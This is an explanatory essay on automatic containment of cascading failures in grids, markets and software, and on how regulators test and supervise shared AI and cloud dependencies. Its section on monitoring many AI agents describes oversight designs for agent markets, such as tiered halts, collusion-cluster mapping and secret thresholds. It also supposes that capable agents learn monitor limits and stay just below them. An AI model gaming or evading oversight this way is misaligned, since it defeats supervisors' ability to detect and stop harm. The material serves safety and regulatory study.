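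The cascade that blacked out San Diego in September 2011 took 11 minutes. The regional coordinator issued no directives during that time, according to the account that PDHonline reproduces. A grid assessment that runs every five minutes would have run at least twice, so better tools and quicker decisions might have helped. The Spanish collapse took only 24 seconds. Such an assessment would have had an 8% chance of starting in that time, and nobody could have agreed on a response by telephone.

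When failures happen this fast, people have to choose the response beforehand and let equipment carry it out. An early warning can only help them prepare. The expert panel on the Spanish blackout wants grid operators to use their existing PMUs to detect oscillations automatically and provide early warnings. With ten minutes' notice, staff might have had time to connect more of the reactors that hold voltage down.

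Trading halts are the best-known automatic containment measure in finance. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. A halt gives traders time to check whether prices reflect real news and gives buyers time to bring in money. It doesn't help a firm that has to raise cash that afternoon and can't sell the shares it holds.

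On power grids, relays disconnect customers in stages as the frequency falls. Each relay acts on the frequency it measures locally, so the system works even if communications fail. Software engineers use a similar safeguard called a circuit breaker. Suppose a program makes 100 calls a second to another service and waits up to two seconds for each answer. If the service stops answering, 200 calls are soon waiting, and the program may run out of memory or threads. When most calls are failing, a circuit breaker rejects new ones immediately. After, say, 30 seconds, it lets a few through and returns to normal if they succeed.

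### Containment that spreads the failure

Just before the San Diego blackout, a single path carried all the power flowing into the area. When that path became overloaded, an automatic scheme at the San Onofre nuclear plant separated San Diego from the grid to the north. The separation cut off the area's remaining supply and led to the loss of the plant's reactors. According to PDHonline's account, it eventually blacked out all of San Diego and part of Mexico. The scheme had worked as designed, and it may have protected the northern grid.

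Disconnecting customers to relieve a power shortage can also make it worse if they have solar panels. If a neighbourhood uses 100 units of power and its roofs produce 120, a relay that disconnects it removes 20 units of net supply from the grid. Operators need current readings from local networks to know which areas to disconnect, which they often lack. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs Spain's transmission grid, reported that it didn't have enough information to assess the disconnections in local networks during the blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) likewise gives only an estimate of the generation lost from units below one megawatt.

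In China, a market-wide halt seems to have sped up the selling it was supposed to stop. Under a rule introduced in January 2016, a fall of 5% stopped trading for 15 minutes and a fall of 7% closed the market for the day. On 7 January the market reopened after the first halt and fell to the second limit within minutes. The limits were so close together that anyone who wanted to sell had a reason to hurry. Regulators suspended the rule that day, after four trading days. By contrast, the US futures market recovered after a five-second pause in 2010, though it isn't certain that the pause caused the recovery.

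Software circuit breakers can overload a service when they reset together. If 1,000 programs stop calling a service at the same time and all try again 30 seconds later, the service gets 1,000 calls at once and may fail again. If each program instead waits a random time of up to a minute, the service gets about 17 calls a second. Automatic removal of faulty servers also needs a limit, because each removal puts more load on the rest, as Amazon's engineers found in 2025. One sensible rule is to stop removing servers once a fifth of them are gone, because by then a faulty health check is a more likely explanation than so many separate breakdowns.

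Before installing any automatic barrier, designers should work out where the load, the orders or the customers will go when it acts. They also have to estimate how often it will act on a false alarm and how long each disruption will last. One false halt a year may be acceptable if it lasts five seconds, but not if restarting takes a day.

### Monitoring many AI agents

Suppose 200 AI agents each normally make 100 trades a minute and are each allowed up to 1,000. If they all speed up to 900, total trading rises ninefold without setting off any individual alarm, so the supervisor has to measure the group's combined trading rate.

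*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, warns that many agents with different skills could together become as capable as a general human-level AI, even if no single agent is. It proposes that agents trade and work in a controlled market, connected to the open internet and real financial systems only through monitored gateways. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and a tamper-proof log would record its actions.

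Automatic monitors would look for warning signs such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of computing power, or agents creating new tools at an unusual rate. The response would come in tiers. At first, the system might charge more for each transaction or limit how often particular agents can act. In the worst case, it would pause all non-essential activity. An analyst would review every halt, and full operation would resume only once someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

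Monitors would also map which agents work with one another, looking for a stable cluster that is becoming much better at solving problems. This is harder than mapping a human social network because agents can copy themselves, create helpers, or disappear and start again. Stopping an agent is also harder, because its helpers will carry on without it unless the system tracks every task the agent has passed on.

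Tomašev and colleagues expect capable agents to learn where the limits are and stay just below them. They therefore want some measures to change over time and remain secret, as in a financial audit. But an honest firm can't design its agents to avoid a limit it doesn't know about, so it may face a halt it could easily have prevented. A supervisor could publish the kinds of behaviour that lead to a halt and keep the exact limits secret.

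The plan by Tomašev and colleagues relies on several layers of defence whose weaknesses are mostly unrelated, which would no longer be true if the same AI model monitored every layer. They warn that agents may act far faster than people can check, and suggest that weaker AI systems might help to supervise stronger ones, though this needs more research. They acknowledge that many of their measures don't yet exist in practice, and they don't say what levels should trigger an alarm or test how often the alarms would be wrong.

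Statisticians have methods for controlling false alarms when a monitor runs continuously. An ordinary test with a 1% error rate, repeated every day, has a 97% chance of giving at least one false alarm in a year. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe prediction-powered risk monitoring, a method by Zhang and colleagues that avoids this problem. It estimates an AI system's running error rate by combining a small number of answers whose correctness is known with a larger number of machine-made judgements. It then calculates a lower limit for the true error rate that stays valid however often someone checks it. The alarm goes off when this lower limit is too high.

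A simpler method of the same family shows how such a guarantee is possible. Suppose a firm accepts an error rate of 1% and wants to know if it rises to 5%. It starts with a score of 1 and checks a random sample of its agents' outputs. It multiplies the score by 5 after each wrong output and by 0.96 (more exactly, 0.95/0.99) after each correct one. If the true error rate is 1%, the expected change at each check is

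0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow on average. A fair bet that starts with £1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100. If the firm raises the alarm at a score of 100, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1% over the whole life of the monitor, not 1% per day.

If the error rate rises to 5%, the score reaches 100 after about 110 checks on average. If it rises only to 2%, the score tends to shrink and the firm may never get an alarm. The firm could run another score designed for smaller changes, but it would take longer to react. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the monitor may still miss some problems.

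The guarantee also requires the chance of an error to be no more than 1% at every check, given everything that has happened before. Agents that share a model may break this condition even if their errors average 1%, because they could make no mistakes for weeks and then all make the same one when an unusual request arrives. Three wrong outputs in a row multiply the score by 125, which is enough to set off a new monitor immediately. The firm would count this as a false alarm if it cared only about the average, but a supervisor worried about agents failing together would want to know about it.

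## What regulators require and what they could require

Few laws yet require anyone to watch a group of AI agents for shared errors. Most existing rules make each organisation test its own systems and repair the weaknesses it finds. Many of these rules followed accidents. The US Congress made grid standards compulsory after the 2003 blackout, and the SEC wrote Regulation SCI after the flash crash and Knight Capital's losses.

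### Who has to test what

NERC's planning standard, TPL-001, covers the North American grid. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and most other financial firms, and a separate 2017 regulation covers firms that trade by algorithm. In the United States, Regulation SCI covers exchanges, clearing houses and a few other central systems, and the market access rule covers brokers that send orders to exchanges. The UK has operational resilience rules for financial firms and newer rules for their most important suppliers, called critical third parties.

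| Rule | Who tests? | What do they test? | How often? | Who sees the result? | What follows a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPL-001 | Grid planners | Simulated loss of single components and of listed combinations | Yearly | Neighbouring planners, and others who need it for reliability | In most cases, a plan to correct the weakness |
| DORA | Financial firms | Systems behind important functions; at selected firms, attacks on live systems | Yearly; attacks usually every three years | Management; supervisors get a summary of each attack test | Repairs, with a written plan after an attack test |
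| EU algorithmic trading rules | Trading firms | New or changed algorithms; all trading systems under heavy traffic | Before each major change; yearly | Senior management; supervisors on request | Repairs |
| Regulation SCI | Exchanges, clearing houses | Capacity, security, and back-up sites | Yearly for back-up sites; at least every three years for simulated attacks | Senior management and the SEC, through a yearly review | Corrective action |
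| Market access rule | Brokers | Whether their limits on orders work | Yearly | The chief executive, who certifies the controls; the SEC on inspection | Prompt correction |
| UK operational resilience rules | Financial firms | Whether important services recover within a set limit | Regularly, and after major changes | The board; regulators on request | Repairs |
| UK critical third parties regime | Designated suppliers | Their services to financial firms | Regularly | Regulators | Repairs; regulators can censure a supplier or restrict its services |

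A bad stress test result rarely breaks the law by itself. A grid planner whose simulation shows an overload complies if it plans a correction, but a planner that skips the study can face a fine of more than $1 million a day. This is sensible, because fining people for every weakness they find would discourage them from looking. Fines after an accident can be small compared with the damage. Knight paid the SEC $12 million for breaking the market access rule, less than 3% of what it had already lost.

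Some rules tie the severity of a test to recent experience. Under the EU's trading rules, a firm must test its systems each year with twice the highest number of messages it handled in the previous six months. A firm that peaked at 10,000 messages a second must test at 20,000, but if its peak was only 4,000, it can test at 8,000, even though traffic in the next crisis won't depend on how quiet those six months were.

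The firm must also check that a new algorithm won't contribute to disorderly trading. It can't determine this alone, because a sale that is harmless by itself may be disorderly when fifty other firms make it too. Most of the rules in the table likewise cover each firm in isolation, but some provide for joint tests. Regulation SCI requires exchanges to test their back-up sites together with important members and to coordinate those tests across the industry. DORA allows several firms that share a supplier to run one pooled attack test on it when separate tests might harm the supplier's other customers.

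Regulation SCI doesn't cover ordinary brokers, so it wouldn't apply to a firm like Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed adding the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

After the loss of a single component, the grid standard generally doesn't let planners cut off customers who could still be supplied. But NERC doesn't count customers whose own equipment disconnects them. A simulation of the July 2024 fault in Virginia could therefore show 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand disconnecting and still meet the standard, as long as voltages and flows stayed within their limits.

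### NERC's alert on data centres

In September 2025 NERC sent utilities a list of recommendations for connecting large users of power. From their replies, it concluded that they generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres. On 4 May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which sets out seven "essential actions":

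1. Planners collect the data they need to model each data centre, including the settings of its back-up power and protective devices.
2. Planners study how much of this demand an area can take, and which faults could make a lot of it disconnect at once.
3. Planners treat growth, new settings or a new use, such as a switch from cryptocurrency mining to AI training, as a reason for a fresh study.
4. Utilities test each site before it enters service, if possible with its computers running and the voltage 10% above and below normal.
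5. Planners and utilities correct weaknesses on the grid's side, and utilities work with customers to keep sites connected through voltage dips as far as the equipment allows.
6. Utilities install fault recorders, which should record continuously at low resolution and in more detail when something triggers them.
7. Grid operators set up direct communication with data centres and send them instructions when an emergency threatens.

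The organisations that received the alert only had to acknowledge it by 11 May and report their progress by 3 August. The alert says that it doesn't oblige them to take the actions and that NERC won't penalise them for not doing so. A utility could therefore comply by truthfully reporting that it had done nothing. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that organisations "must implement" the actions, but this contradicts the alert. NERC will combine the responses into an anonymised report for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards.

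The first action is probably the most valuable, because it should reveal devices that count voltage dips. The fourth action's commissioning test is much milder than the real events. In July 2024 the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal several times in a row, so a site could pass the test at 90% of normal voltage and still disconnect at the third dip. The fifth action again excludes customers' own disconnections from the losses that planners should prevent. All seven actions are addressed to the grid's planners, owners and operators, because the owners of data centres had no duties under NERC's standards.

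NERC has since proposed to change that with new standards, which passed a final industry ballot in October, according to *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (Patel, 2026). *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the standards would apply to sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC's May draft of the criteria for registering data centres had lower thresholds of 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts.

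That difference could matter in Virginia, where the 60 or so sites that left the grid in July 2024 dropped an average of about 25 megawatts each, which is above the lower threshold but only half the higher one. Many of the sites may have had more total demand than they dropped, so the average doesn't show how many would be exempt from the standards. Planners would need to know how much of an area's demand comes from sites just under 50 megawatts, since these can disconnect together as easily as large ones.

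NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November, about 28 months after the first large event (Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM's proposals include "ride-through" rules, which specify the disturbances a site must withstand without disconnecting from the grid. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) quotes PJM as saying that these rules are meant to guard against a repeat of July 2026.

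### Suppliers that many firms share

Financial regulators have moved faster to supervise shared suppliers. In November 2025, EU authorities named 19 technology companies as critical to finance, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This lets the authorities supervise them directly (Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025)).

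Although EU regulators supervise suppliers directly under DORA, they can only recommend changes to a supplier's services. They can fine a supplier that refuses to provide information or allow an inspection. If a supplier rejects the recommended changes, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it. That order would be hard to carry out, because a bank that depends on one cloud provider can't move its systems quickly. In the UK survey of October 2026, only a minority of firms had tested a plan for leaving a supplier.

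Section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the UK Treasury designate suppliers as critical. It designated companies belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle from 13 July 2026, and in November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. Designated suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents.

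None of the nine is mainly a developer of AI models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their clouds, but oversight covers only the services that the authorities consider systemic, so designating a company doesn't automatically bring its AI models under supervision. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says that banks and other financial firms remain responsible for managing their suppliers and planning for failures, even when a supplier is designated.

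### What the EU AI Act adds

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that offer a general-purpose AI model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

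The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently from finance, to mean large-scale harm from the most capable models, for instance to public safety. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The code requires them to always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other risks, but herding in financial markets isn't one of the four.

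Evaluating a model is also different from testing a service that depends on it. A bank's payment assistant combines a model with the bank's instructions, customer records, spending limits and a fallback for when the model doesn't answer. If the assistant can't move more than £50 without a person's approval, even serious mistakes by the model may do little harm. The service may also go down, however good the model is, if the developer withdraws the version the bank has tested.

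The developer can't see most of the bank's arrangements, and the bank usually doesn't know what the developer changes. DORA requires the bank to test its service, and the AI Act requires the developer to evaluate the model. Neither law specifically requires anyone to test what happens when many banks running the same model come under stress at the same time.

The Act has further rules for high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in the electricity supply. Developers of these systems will have to keep monitoring them after sale, which is closer to what a grid operator needs. Under a 2026 amendment, those duties begin in December 2027.

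### Incidents that nobody has to report

Reporting criteria affect which incidents regulators can compare. The AI Act counts a disruption to critical infrastructure as a serious incident only if it is "serious and irreversible". The Amazon outage of October 2025 stopped payments at several banks, but Amazon restored the service the same day. If an AI model had caused the outage, its developer could have argued that the disruption was reversible and so didn't need to be reported under this criterion.

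DORA has more precise criteria, but they apply to one firm at a time. Unless someone has broken into its systems, a firm has to report an incident as major only if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two thresholds. One threshold is 10% of the service's customers, or 100,000 of them, and another is two hours of downtime for an important function.

A fault at a supplier shared by 20 banks, each with two million customers, could stop payments for 80,000 customers at each bank for 90 minutes. Every bank would be below both thresholds. If none crossed more than one of the other thresholds, such as €100,000 in costs, no bank would have to report a major incident, although 1.6 million people couldn't pay. In the UK, a supplier designated by the Treasury might have to report the fault, which would partly close the gap.

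DORA defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of a firm's systems, so silent degradation may not count. A credit model that becomes less accurate as its applicants change hasn't had a security failure in the ordinary sense, even if it misjudges thousands of people. Reporting criteria also tend to exclude near misses, as they did with the oscillations before the Spanish blackout, so regulators see few of the cases in which a stressed system survived.

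Regulators could add a simpler report for incidents that are small at each firm but involve a shared supplier or model. Firms would have to name the supplier, the version and the start time, which might take ten minutes. A supervisor who received 20 reports naming the same supplier in an hour would know that the firms had a common problem.

### Britain's argument over AI stress tests

On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee said that the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury weren't doing enough about AI in finance. It noted that the regulators ran no AI-specific cyber or market stress tests and recommended that they start (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The regime for doing so had existed for more than a year, but the Treasury had not yet designated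 anyone.

In April the Bank rejected the committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden wrote that it was already using scenario analysis and simulations, with a focus on herding (Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*). The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed this "to some extent" but criticised the Treasury for not using its powers.

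The two sides disagreed partly because the Bank's simulations use artificial markets to study how agents might behave, while the committee wanted tests of how real firms would cope. A simulation can help the Bank design such a test, but it doesn't show whether a particular bank can operate without its model.

In June, Breeden set out options for a financial system with more autonomous AI, including market-wide kill switches, separate back-up systems and new ways to rebuild a bank's core systems. She also asked whether the goals that firms give their trading agents could include public objectives. For example, an agent might accept a slightly worse price to avoid selling into a falling market. Firms would probably do this only if a rule covered all of them, because a firm acting alone would bear the cost while its rivals benefited from the calmer market.

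By October, AI was among the subjects under discussion for the Bank's next system-wide exploratory scenario, but Claims Journal reports that officials had made no decision. The exercise on private markets already includes a fall in AI companies' valuations, but this tests losses on AI investments, not trading by AI.

The Bank then made a firmer commitment on cyber risk. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank's 2027 operational resilience test will include a scenario involving frontier AI, the most capable models. The Bank also scheduled an exercise for December 2026 on how the authorities would coordinate during several simultaneous AI-related incidents, and it is updating CBEST to reflect attackers' current capabilities. Nine suppliers have also been designated, so the committee has obtained much of what it asked for, except a test of how AI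 agents would trade in a crisis.

The Bank has a reasonable case for waiting to run a system-wide exercise on autonomous trading agents. Only about two firms in the October survey reported agents with broad autonomy, so most participants would have to guess how agents they don't yet own would behave. But the first system-wide exercise took about a year and a half from launch to final report, so if the Bank waits until autonomous trading is common, its findings will arrive well after the risk does. It could shorten the delay by asking firms now to record their trading agents' versions, instructions and decisions, which a later test would need anyway.

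Other supervisors have started by questioning banks. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators are asking banks what limits they set on AI agents, whether they can trace an agent's decisions, how they would shut one down and whether they use Chinese models. The European Central Bank gave lenders until the end of October to produce plans against AI-enabled cyberattacks. One source said that euro-area banks must also map their AI use and be able to switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way, and that some had significant gaps.

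These questions could reveal a lot about each bank, but supervisors would have to compare the answers to learn about the system. If thirty banks each plan to replace a failed model with the same alternative, its supplier may not have the capacity to serve them all, and no single bank's answer would show that. Supervisors would have to make some of these comparisons across borders. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wants countries to cooperate more on testing models before and after release, and named China in particular (Milliken and Seers).

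### Registers and shared incident data

A dependency register lists the suppliers, software and sites that each organisation relies on. DORA already requires financial firms to keep one for their technology contracts. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* notes that the EU authorities started from these registers when they chose the 19 critical suppliers. The main benefit is that supervisors can find common-mode failures before they happen. The main drawback is the work of keeping the register current, which matters because an outdated one can be worse than none if people trust it.

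Contracts also show only part of the supply chain. If ten banks use five AI suppliers, two banks to each, the register shows little concentration. But if three of those suppliers rent the same data centre, a fire there could affect six banks. A useful register therefore has to include the suppliers' own suppliers, at least for important services.

A complete map would show an attacker where to strike, so supervisors could keep it to themselves and tell each firm only about its own shared dependencies. Attackers already know that the largest cloud providers matter, so the added danger comes mostly from exposing small, obscure suppliers that many firms use. Defenders are also most likely to overlook these suppliers, which makes the map worth having if supervisors can protect it.

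PJM's experience suggests regulators may find it easier to collect information than to act on it. On 9 October FERC approved PJM's registry of sites that use 50 megawatts or more. In the same decision, FERC rejected a plan that would have let new sites connect without bringing matching capacity if they agreed to have their power cut ahead of grid emergencies. According to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*, FERC found that the plan would intrude on the states' powers over retail rates and appeared to discriminate against large users.

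Shared incident data would help with faults too rare for one firm to study. If a fault occurs once in 50 years at a typical firm, that firm has only about a 10% chance of seeing it in five years. A hundred firms that pool their records should see about ten cases in the same period. Sharing data would mainly take staff time, some of it during an incident, when staff are busiest.

Firms may also keep quiet if a report can lead to a fine or a lawsuit. Aviation partly addresses this problem through confidential reporting. NASA collects reports from US pilots and others, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't fine or suspend someone who reports an unintended violation within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Confidentiality would be harder to achieve in finance, because readers could guess the bank from a detail such as "about 20 million retail customers".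 Supervisors might have to publish only the mechanism of the fault, without the firm's size or the date.

### Joint tests and staged release

The exercises planned in Britain bring together banks, their regulators and some suppliers. A test across sectors would add grid operators, telephone companies and data centres, and could expose plans that work on their own but conflict with one another. For example, 100 sites may each hold enough diesel for 24 hours and have a contract for daily deliveries from the same fuel company. If that company can make only 40 deliveries a day, 60 sites will run out on the second day of a blackout, even if each has passed a 12-hour test of its own generators.

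Such tests take a lot of expensive staff time, and participants may prepare for the test instead of for a real crisis. A firm that knows the date can put its best engineers on duty, and one that knows the scenario can rehearse a single response. To limit this, organisers can announce the week but not the hour, and add a fault that wasn't in the briefing. Some preparation, such as filling fuel tanks, is useful in any case, though organisers should check three months later that the tanks are still full.

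Regulators could also require staged release, which CrowdStrike now uses, for software that many critical organisations share. If banks install an update in four groups, the supplier should make sure no region has all its banks in the same group. Staged release can limit the damage from a bad update, and with AI models it could also let supervisors compare firms on the old version with firms on the new one to see whether their behaviour had changed.

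The serious objection to releasing a security update in stages is that attackers can study it while the last groups are still waiting for it. Whether staging is still safer depends on how long attackers need. If they need three days, four groups updated at 12-hour intervals will all have the update after 36 hours, before an attack is ready. If AI cuts the time to six hours, the last group would be exposed for 30 hours, and releasing to everyone at once may be the smaller risk. A rule would therefore have to let suppliers shorten the intervals in an emergency and require them to explain why afterwards.

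### Recovery requirements

In October, Breeden told a conference in Bangkok that it was no longer enough to assume attackers wouldn't get through (Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026)). The Bank is discussing "bare metal" recovery with large banks, in which a bank can restore its core services on systems entirely independent of its normal ones. She has also raised the possibility of one institution taking over another's basic functions, and cited Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme of 2022 as an example.

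A recovery requirement has a major advantage over a scenario test, because nobody has to predict the cause of the failure. A bank that can rebuild its account records within a day can do so whether they were destroyed by a cyberattack, a faulty update or an AI agent that deleted the wrong database, as long as it holds a clean copy of the data.

An independent recovery system is expensive, and a bank may not find it worth the cost. Suppose the system costs £60 million a year, a disastrous outage has a 1% chance each year, and the system would prevent 80% of the damage. If the outage would cost the bank £5 billion, the system saves the bank £40 million a year on average, so the bank loses money by building it. If the outage would also cost the bank's customers and other firms £10 billion, the total saving is £120 million a year, twice the cost. This gap between private and public benefit is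 the main argument for a requirement. So far, British authorities prefer to work with the industry and don't intend to introduce one, according to the sources in Khaleej Times.

Uniform requirements can also make firms more alike. If ten banks buy the same recovery product, one flaw could leave them all without a backup. Regulators can reduce the problem by specifying the result, such as restoring account balances within 24 hours, and leaving the method to the firms. They would still need a register of suppliers to see whether the firms had all chosen the same one.

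### Market-wide kill switches

EU rules already require each algorithmic trading firm to have a "kill functionality" that cancels all its outstanding orders at once. Breeden has suggested a market-wide guardrail that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. This would address a danger that firms' own switches don't, because each firm may see only its own modest sales and find no reason to stop.

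A switch that stopped only AI traders would remove buyers as well as sellers. If AI agents account for 60 of 100 sell orders and 50 of 70 buy orders, 70% of the sell orders can be filled while the agents are trading. Once they stop, 40 sell orders face 20 buy orders, so only half can be filled. Prices might then fall faster. Agents that had bought shares and were about to sell futures against them would also be left holding the shares without the hedge.

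The regulator could instead pause everyone, as existing halts do, or limit only the size of new sell orders from AI agents. Either would avoid removing the buyers. The second option would require exchanges to know which orders come from AI agents. European exchanges already make members mark orders that an algorithm generates, but the mark doesn't identify the AI model behind the order, so an official couldn't use it to stop everyone who relies on one faulty model.

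Someone also has to decide when to press the switch, and that person could be wrong or too slow. An automatic trigger is faster, but traders may rush to sell before it acts, as they did in China in 2016. A switch that can stop a whole market would also attract attackers. It is easiest to justify for faults that officials can identify with confidence, for instance when a developer announces that its latest version is doing the opposite of what it is told. In a general panic, officials are unlikely to know whether AI is the cause, so an ordinary halt would be safer.

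### Testing or looser coupling

Regulators could instead spend the money for these measures on reducing coupling directly. They could require larger reserves, more time between automatic actions, or limits on how much of a sector may depend on one supplier. The branching model gives a rough comparison. If each failure causes 0.9 others on average, the expected total is 10 failures. A testing programme that finds and repairs the connections behind a fifth of the spread lowers the average to 0.72 and the total to about 3.6. Buffers that weaken every connection by a fifth would have the same effect.

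Buffers also weaken connections that nobody has discovered, while a test can help only with the connections it exposes. But everyone pays for the extra reserves every day, including those whose connections were never dangerous. Testing is cheaper when a few connections cause most of the damage and testers have a good chance of finding them.

Compulsory tests can also increase coupling if firms change their behaviour to suit them. When a supervisor publishes its scenario and its models, banks may copy the models and buy whatever assets do best in the test. In 2013 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned that this could create a "model monoculture" with a single point of failure. The Fed kept parts of its models secret for years, then proposed in October 2025 to publish them, partly because banks couldn't challenge results they couldn't reproduce. Both concerns are reasonable,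 so a supervisor could publish how its models work but vary the scenarios, and add a few scenarios that don't affect how much capital a bank must hold.

The data centres in Virginia are a good case for changing the equipment. With a better study, planners would have expected the loss of 1,500 megawatts, but they would still have had to keep enough flexible generation ready to deal with it. A ride-through rule, which would require sites to stay connected during voltage dips, could prevent much of the loss. Owners have some reason to resist, because staying connected through deep dips may damage their servers or cooling equipment. They can address part of that concern by running the servers on batteries during each dip and automatically returning the load to the grid afterwards, as many sites already do.

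Even with such a rule, somebody has to test, because a site may comply on paper while one device still counts to three, and an engineer may change a setting a year after the inspection. So where investigators know the mechanism of a failure and it acts faster than people can, regulators have good reason to require a design change and use tests to check it. For AI agents in financial markets, nobody yet knows which connections matter most, so supervisors would first have to run joint tests to learn which ones to loosen. In the meantime, recovery requirements offer some protection whatever the cause of a failure.
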